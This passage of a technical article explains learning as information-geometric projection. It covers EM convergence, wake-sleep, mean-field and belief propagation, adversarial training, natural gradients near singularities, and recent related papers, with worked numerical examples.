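The divergence never increases and cannot go below zero, so it converges. This does not guarantee that the parameters converge, or that they converge to a useful point. Gunawardana and Byrne proved a stronger result for discrete variables. They assumed that every model gives every pattern a positive probability, that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and that the parameters range over a closed and bounded set. Under these conditions, every limit point of the algorithm is a pair (q, p) in which each member is a nearest point to the other. If the parameters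 of p are not on the boundary of their range, the gradient of the likelihood is zero at those parameters.

The proof uses the divergence to measure progress. Outside the set of such pairs, each round of EM lowers the divergence. The steps also satisfy a form of continuity that prevents the sequence from stalling at a point where another round would still lower the divergence. A Boltzmann machine with finite weights meets the positivity condition, but its weights have no natural bound. Normal mixtures with adjustable variances have a related problem because a variance may shrink to zero.

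Even when the theorem applies, a zero gradient does not imply a good fit. Gunawardana and Byrne give the example of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. Someone tosses it twice and reports only that the two results matched. The likelihood is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is highest at θ = 0 and θ = 1. EM replaces θ by θ²/(θ² + (1 − θ)²). It moves θ from 0.3 to 0.155 and on towards 0, and it moves any starting value above 0.5 towards 1. If θ starts at exactly 0.5, it stays there, even though the likelihood is lowest at that value.

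The normal mixture has a similar trap. If both means start at 0, each component is equally likely to have produced each observation, so both means stay at 0. This point is a saddle, because the likelihood rises if the means move apart and falls if they move in the same direction. A small random difference between the starting means is enough to escape it, but would not be enough to escape a local minimum of the divergence, such as the seven-code solutions that Ackley and colleagues found in Boltzmann machines. Those solutions are also fixed points of em, because em and the 1985 rule stop at the same points.

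Local minima can occur because the data manifold is m-flat, while the model manifold is flat in a different sense and generally not m-flat. KL(q‖p) is jointly convex in q and p, so if both manifolds were m-flat, and therefore closed under mixing of probabilities, every local minimum would be a global one. Csiszár treats alternating projection between two convex sets of this kind.

It is m-flat in a mixture where only the weights are unknown. With the two normal components fixed at ±1 and a starting weight of 0.9 on the second, EM moves that weight to 0.668, then to 0.545, and then towards the best value of 0.5. Any starting weight strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the same value.

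The convergence result also covers some approximate versions of EM. Gunawardana and Byrne showed that Neal and Hinton's incremental version still converges to points of zero gradient under mild conditions, even though the likelihood may fall in some rounds. Restricting q to a simpler family can remove that guarantee. In the coin example, suppose the probability that q assigns to two heads must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Starting from θ = 0.3, the algorithm then moves to 0.4 in one round and stops, and the likelihood falls from 0.58 to 0.52.

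## What did later research do with the idea of learning as projection?

An exact E-step needs a probability for every pattern of the hidden units, which is out of reach in a large network. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published a way round this, the wake–sleep algorithm, which trains a second network to guess the hidden values. The first network, the generative model p, produces hidden values h and then visible values v. The second, the recognition model q, goes from v to h. Training alternates between two phases:

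- **Wake.** Take v from the data, draw h from q(h|v), and adjust p to make the pair more probable.
- **Sleep.** Let p generate pairs (v, h), and adjust q to make each h more probable given its v.

In 1998, *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, by Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara, showed that the wake-sleep algorithm differs from EM, even though its recognition model seems to take the place of the E-step. The wake phase lowers KL(q‖p) by changing p, so it is a gradual m-step. An e-step would lower the same divergence by changing q, but the sleep phase lowers KL(p‖q) instead. Hino and colleagues therefore class both phases as m-projections. Because the two phases reduce different divergences, neither divergence has to fall from one round to the next, and the proof that EM never worsens the fit does not apply to wake-sleep.

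### When wake–sleep converges

Ikeda and colleagues studied factor analysis with a single hidden factor. The generative model is x = gy + noise, where y is standard normal, g is a vector of loadings, and the noise is independent across the visible variables. The recognition model estimates y as a weighted sum rᵀx plus noise of variance s². They looked for a quantity that falls throughout learning but found none, so they followed KL(q‖p) in continuous time. The changes in g, r and the generative model's noise variances lower it, but the change in s² may raise it.

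With two visible variables, and with both loadings and both noise variances equal to 1, the correct recognition weights are 1/3 each and the correct s² is also 1/3. If r is zero, the sleep phase moves s² towards 1, because predicting y without x gives a mean squared error equal to the full variance of y. KL(q‖p) is lowest at s² = 1/3, so raising s² from 0.5 increases it. But r converges to its correct value regardless of s², and as it does, the sleep phase's target for s² also converges to 1/3. The divergence can therefore rise temporarily without preventing convergence. This argument assumes averaged, infinitely small updates and ignores sampling noise.

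Wake–sleep works here because the recognition model can represent the true conditional distribution p(h|v), so both divergences reach their minimum at the same q. Besides a new proof, the geometry suggested a variant in which the network "sleeps well", running the sleep phase until q stops changing before each wake phase. This long sleep amounts to an exact e-step, and the algorithm becomes a generalised EM, in which the M-step improves the model without fully maximising its objective.

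Ikeda and colleagues also used the projection view to show where wake–sleep fails. They passed the recognition model's guess through a nonlinear function, so that the model could no longer match p(h|v), and derived the best recognition distribution q under each divergence. The conditions for the best q differ between the divergences, so wake–sleep generally misses the maximum-likelihood solution.

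Their counterexample is algebraic, but a small binary network shows how much wake-sleep learning can worsen a model. Two hidden units are independent, and each is on with probability 0.5. Each of two visible units is on with probability 0.9 if the hidden units agree and 0.1 if they differ. The visible units then agree 82 per cent of the time. Suppose the data have exactly this distribution, learning starts at this model, and q must treat the hidden units as independent given v. Whatever v is, each hidden unit is on half the time, so a full sleep phase makes q uniform. The hidden units are then unrelated to the visible units under q, so a full wake phase makes the visible units independent of each other. The divergence from the data rises from 0 to 0.222. An e-step under the same restriction would concentrate q on one hidden pattern for each of the two most common visible patterns, and after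 refitting, the visible units would agree 84 per cent of the time.

Ay (2020), in *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning*, observes that a recognition model rich enough to avoid the problem might need a very large network, and that those used in practice may not meet the condition. So the guarantee probably does not cover most real uses.

### Mean-field approximation and belief propagation

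The free-running averages of a Boltzmann machine pose the same choice between two directions. Suppose we replace a machine q by a distribution r in which all the units are independent. The m-projection, which minimises KL(q‖r), keeps every unit's on-rate. Those on-rates are exactly what we wanted to know, so finding this projection is as hard as the original problem. The e-projection minimises KL(r‖q), which involves averages under r only. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation for each on-rate mᵢ:

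mᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−hᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼmⱼ))

Physicists already knew this as the naive mean-field equation. The geometry explained why it can have several solutions, a known defect. The e-projection onto the independent distributions need not be unique, as with the pair of units that agreed 90 per cent of the time. With symmetric biases like that pair's, the extra solutions appear once the weight passes 4, which corresponds to 88 per cent agreement. Amari, Ikeda and Shimokawa, in *Information Geometry of α-Projection in Mean Field Approximation*, note that a large network with strong weights may have exponentially many solutions. They also define a family of projections that runs continuously from one direction to the other, and the single solution splits along the way.

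Tanaka, in *A Theory of Mean Field Approximation*, used the geometry more constructively. He described each machine by both its on-rates and its weights, a mixed coordinate system in which changes in one are orthogonal to changes in the other. Holding the on-rates fixed, he expanded the free energy in powers of the weights. Stopping at the first power gives the naive mean-field equation, and stopping at the second adds a correction that Thouless, Anderson and Palmer (TAP) had published in 1977 for magnetic materials. Both results were already known, but the series also provides a way to derive higher-order corrections, and Tanaka worked out second- and third-order learning algorithms. The expansion also contradicts the belief that mean-field methods need large networks, because their validity depends on whether the higher-order terms vanish.

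Belief propagation, a method from artificial intelligence, passes messages along the connections instead. Ikeda, Tanaka and Amari (2003), in *Stochastic Reasoning, Free Energy and Information Geometry*, express each message through an m-projection. Each connection has its own model, which keeps that connection and replaces the others with adjustments to the biases. Because this model has only one connection, it is easy to project onto the independent distributions, and the projection shows how that connection shifts the biases. The algorithm then applies this shift in the other models and repeats the process.

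When the method settles, all the one-connection models have the same on-rates, so they lie in a common m-flat set. The e-flat set through them contains the original machine. If the network has no loops, the machine also lies in the m-flat set, and the on-rates are exact. If the network has loops, the machine generally lies outside the m-flat set, which causes the error. Besides explaining this existing method, the same paper derives a family of new algorithms by imposing the m-flat and e-flat conditions in different ways.

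The smallest network with a loop has three units, all connected. With weights of 2 and biases of −1.8, the methods give these on-rates:

| Method | On-rate of each unit |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.609 |
| Naive mean field | 0.806 |
| Second order (TAP) | 0.601 |
| Belief propagation | 0.631 |

The naive method's large error comes from projecting in the easier direction, not from picking the wrong solution, since each equation has only one symmetric solution here.

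### Adversarial training as two projections

A generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images with some distribution G. The discriminator estimates D(x), the probability that an image x came from the real distribution P. The best possible D is P/(P + G), so for a given G, learning D amounts to learning the midpoint (P + G)/2. Hino and colleagues therefore interpret the discriminator's training as an m-projection of the midpoint onto the distributions the discriminator can represent. They interpret the generator's training as an e-projection of that estimate onto the distributions it can produce.

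This reading is only approximate, because the projection describes a small generator step and not a full one. Suppose there are only two possible images, with real probabilities of 0.5 each, and the generator produces them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The midpoint is (0.65, 0.35), and a flexible generator that e-projected it onto its own distributions would move there, closing half the gap in each round. Actual training instead holds D fixed, at 0.385 for the first image and 0.714 for the second, so a generator trained to completion against this D would produce only the second. The two objectives have the same gradient at the starting point but differ away from it. The distributions of a deep generator are also not generally flat, so the projection is not guaranteed to be unique. Others had already found the algorithm without the geometry, which here redescribes it.

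### Avoiding the e-projection

When the data manifold fixes only k averages, each e-step requires a convex minimisation in k variables. Hayashi (2024), in *Bregman-divergence-based Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, calls this minimisation the bottleneck of the em algorithm and removes it. His method builds the fixed averages into the coordinates, so that only the free ones remain. It then moves the corresponding natural parameters by a small step and renormalises.

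The drawback is that an intermediate point may assign a negative "probability" to some outcome. Hayashi extends the objective to such points by replacing any value inside a logarithm that is below a small threshold with the threshold itself, which gives most of these points a very high objective value.

He tested the method on the data compression problem of finding the least information a code can keep about a three-valued source while holding its average error to a set level. The answer is 0.100 in natural-logarithm units. His method was initially ahead of an em algorithm that used Newton's method for the inner problem, when the Newton iterations were counted. This comparison covers only one three-by-three example and ignores how long each iteration takes. The method would not help an ordinary Boltzmann machine much, because the machine's e-step only conditions on the data and its m-step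 takes most of the computation.

### The natural gradient after 1992

*Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, which Amari published in 1998, extended the corrected rule for Boltzmann machines to any model with a Fisher matrix, and researchers applied this general version in reinforcement learning and robotics. Inverting the Fisher matrix still took a lot of computation, so most later methods approximate it.

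Ay showed that some networks need less approximation than that. If the connections are directed and form no cycles, the joint distribution is a product of each unit's conditional distribution given its inputs. For fixed inputs, the derivative of each factor's log-probability with respect to its parameters averages to zero. Every entry of the Fisher matrix that pairs parameters of two different units is therefore zero, so the matrix has one block per unit.

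Ay compares two networks with three visible units, nine hidden units and 27 connections. If all the hidden units sit in one layer, 486 of the 729 entries in the Fisher information matrix are zero. If they form three layers, 648 are zero, and the matrix can be inverted as nine separate three-by-three blocks. The structure of a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose connections have no direction, does not force any entries to be zero. Amari, Ryo Karakida and Masafumi Oizumi had found something similar in 2018 for large multilayer networks with random weights, where the matrix has one block per unit, apart from small terms.

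In *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, Várady, Volpi and colleagues (2020) used the block structure to build an algorithm that applies the natural gradient to an improved form of wake–sleep without approximating the structure of the Fisher matrix.

This simplification applies to the joint distribution of visible and hidden units, but the fit to data depends only on the visible units. The Fisher metrics of the two distributions can differ greatly. For example, if a hidden unit has a bias of zero and no effect on the visible units, the Fisher information for that bias is 0.25 in the joint distribution and zero in the visible one. Ay writes the visible matrix as the joint matrix minus a second matrix that generally lacks the block structure. Adding a recognition model can restore this structure, but only if changing one unit's generative parameters affects the recognition parameters of that unit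 alone, which Ay says is typically not the case.

### Where the surface stops being smooth

At a singular point, some change in the parameters leaves the distribution the same to first order, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. Ay uses a generalised inverse for networks that have more parameters than their set of distributions has dimensions, but restricts the theory to points where that set is smooth.

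An equal mixture of two normal curves with means ±μ shows what happens near a singularity. When μ is close to zero, the Fisher information for μ is about 2μ², which vanishes at μ = 0. The divergence between the mixture and the single curve at μ = 0 grows as μ⁴/4 rather than as the square of μ. Moving the means from 0 to ±0.1 therefore produces a divergence of only 0.000025, while shifting a single normal curve by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005.

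For the observations −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ordinary gradient near μ = 0 is about 1.5μ, so learning that starts close to the singular point moves away from it slowly. Researchers call this slow stretch a plateau. The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which gives about 0.75/μ. This grows as μ approaches 0, so learning escapes the plateau quickly. But at μ = 0.1 the natural gradient is about 7.5, so a step with learning rate 1 would far overshoot the best value of μ, 1.44.

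### Work from 2025 and 2026

The most direct descendant, *Structured quantum learning via em algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (2025), presents a new algorithm that extends the em algorithm's alternating e- and m-projections to quantum Boltzmann machines, where probabilities become matrices that need not commute. Gradient training of quantum models can stall on "barren plateaus", and the new algorithm is meant to reduce that problem by using projections in place of ordinary gradient steps.

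*Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) cites Amari's 1995 work in its interpretation of dependency networks, an existing method that learns a separate conditional distribution for each variable given the rest and generates samples by redrawing one variable at a time. Each redraw is an m-projection onto the set of distributions with that variable's learned conditional, because it replaces the variable's conditional and keeps the distribution of the other variables. The separately learned conditionals may contradict each other, so it is not obvious what distribution the sampling settles on. The projection view leads to the question of how to bring that distribution close to a desired one. *A Generalization of Amari's Bayesian Duality* (2026) also cites Amari, including both of his 1995 papers, and takes its subject from his later work on neural networks.

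*RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on training language models by reward, describes a procedure that closely matches the structure of Amari's em algorithm. A model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones. If three answers have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and only the first two are correct, keeping those gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Of all distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the original model, at a divergence of −log 0.4, or 0.916. This step is therefore an e-projection onto an m-flat set, which Csiszár had earlier called an I-projection. Refitting the model to the kept answers is an m-projection. The paper uses the alternation between these steps to explain why learning from a model's own samples tends to disturb its earlier abilities less. The mathematics is the same as Amari's, but the paper's terms are at least as close to those of Csiszár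 and EM as to his.

Two other methods only resemble the framework. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) reweights a group of sampled answers by the exponential of their rewards and shows that a standard training objective minimises the divergence from the model to the reweighted distribution, the same direction as naive mean field. *DiffEM* (2025) uses EM to learn from corrupted examples with diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Each round improves the fit, up to the error from an imperfect M-step. Its convergence proof relies on mirror descent, a general optimisation method, rather than on flat manifolds. Hayashi proved, however, that his projection algorithm takes the same steps as mirror descent when the objective satisfies a convexity condition.
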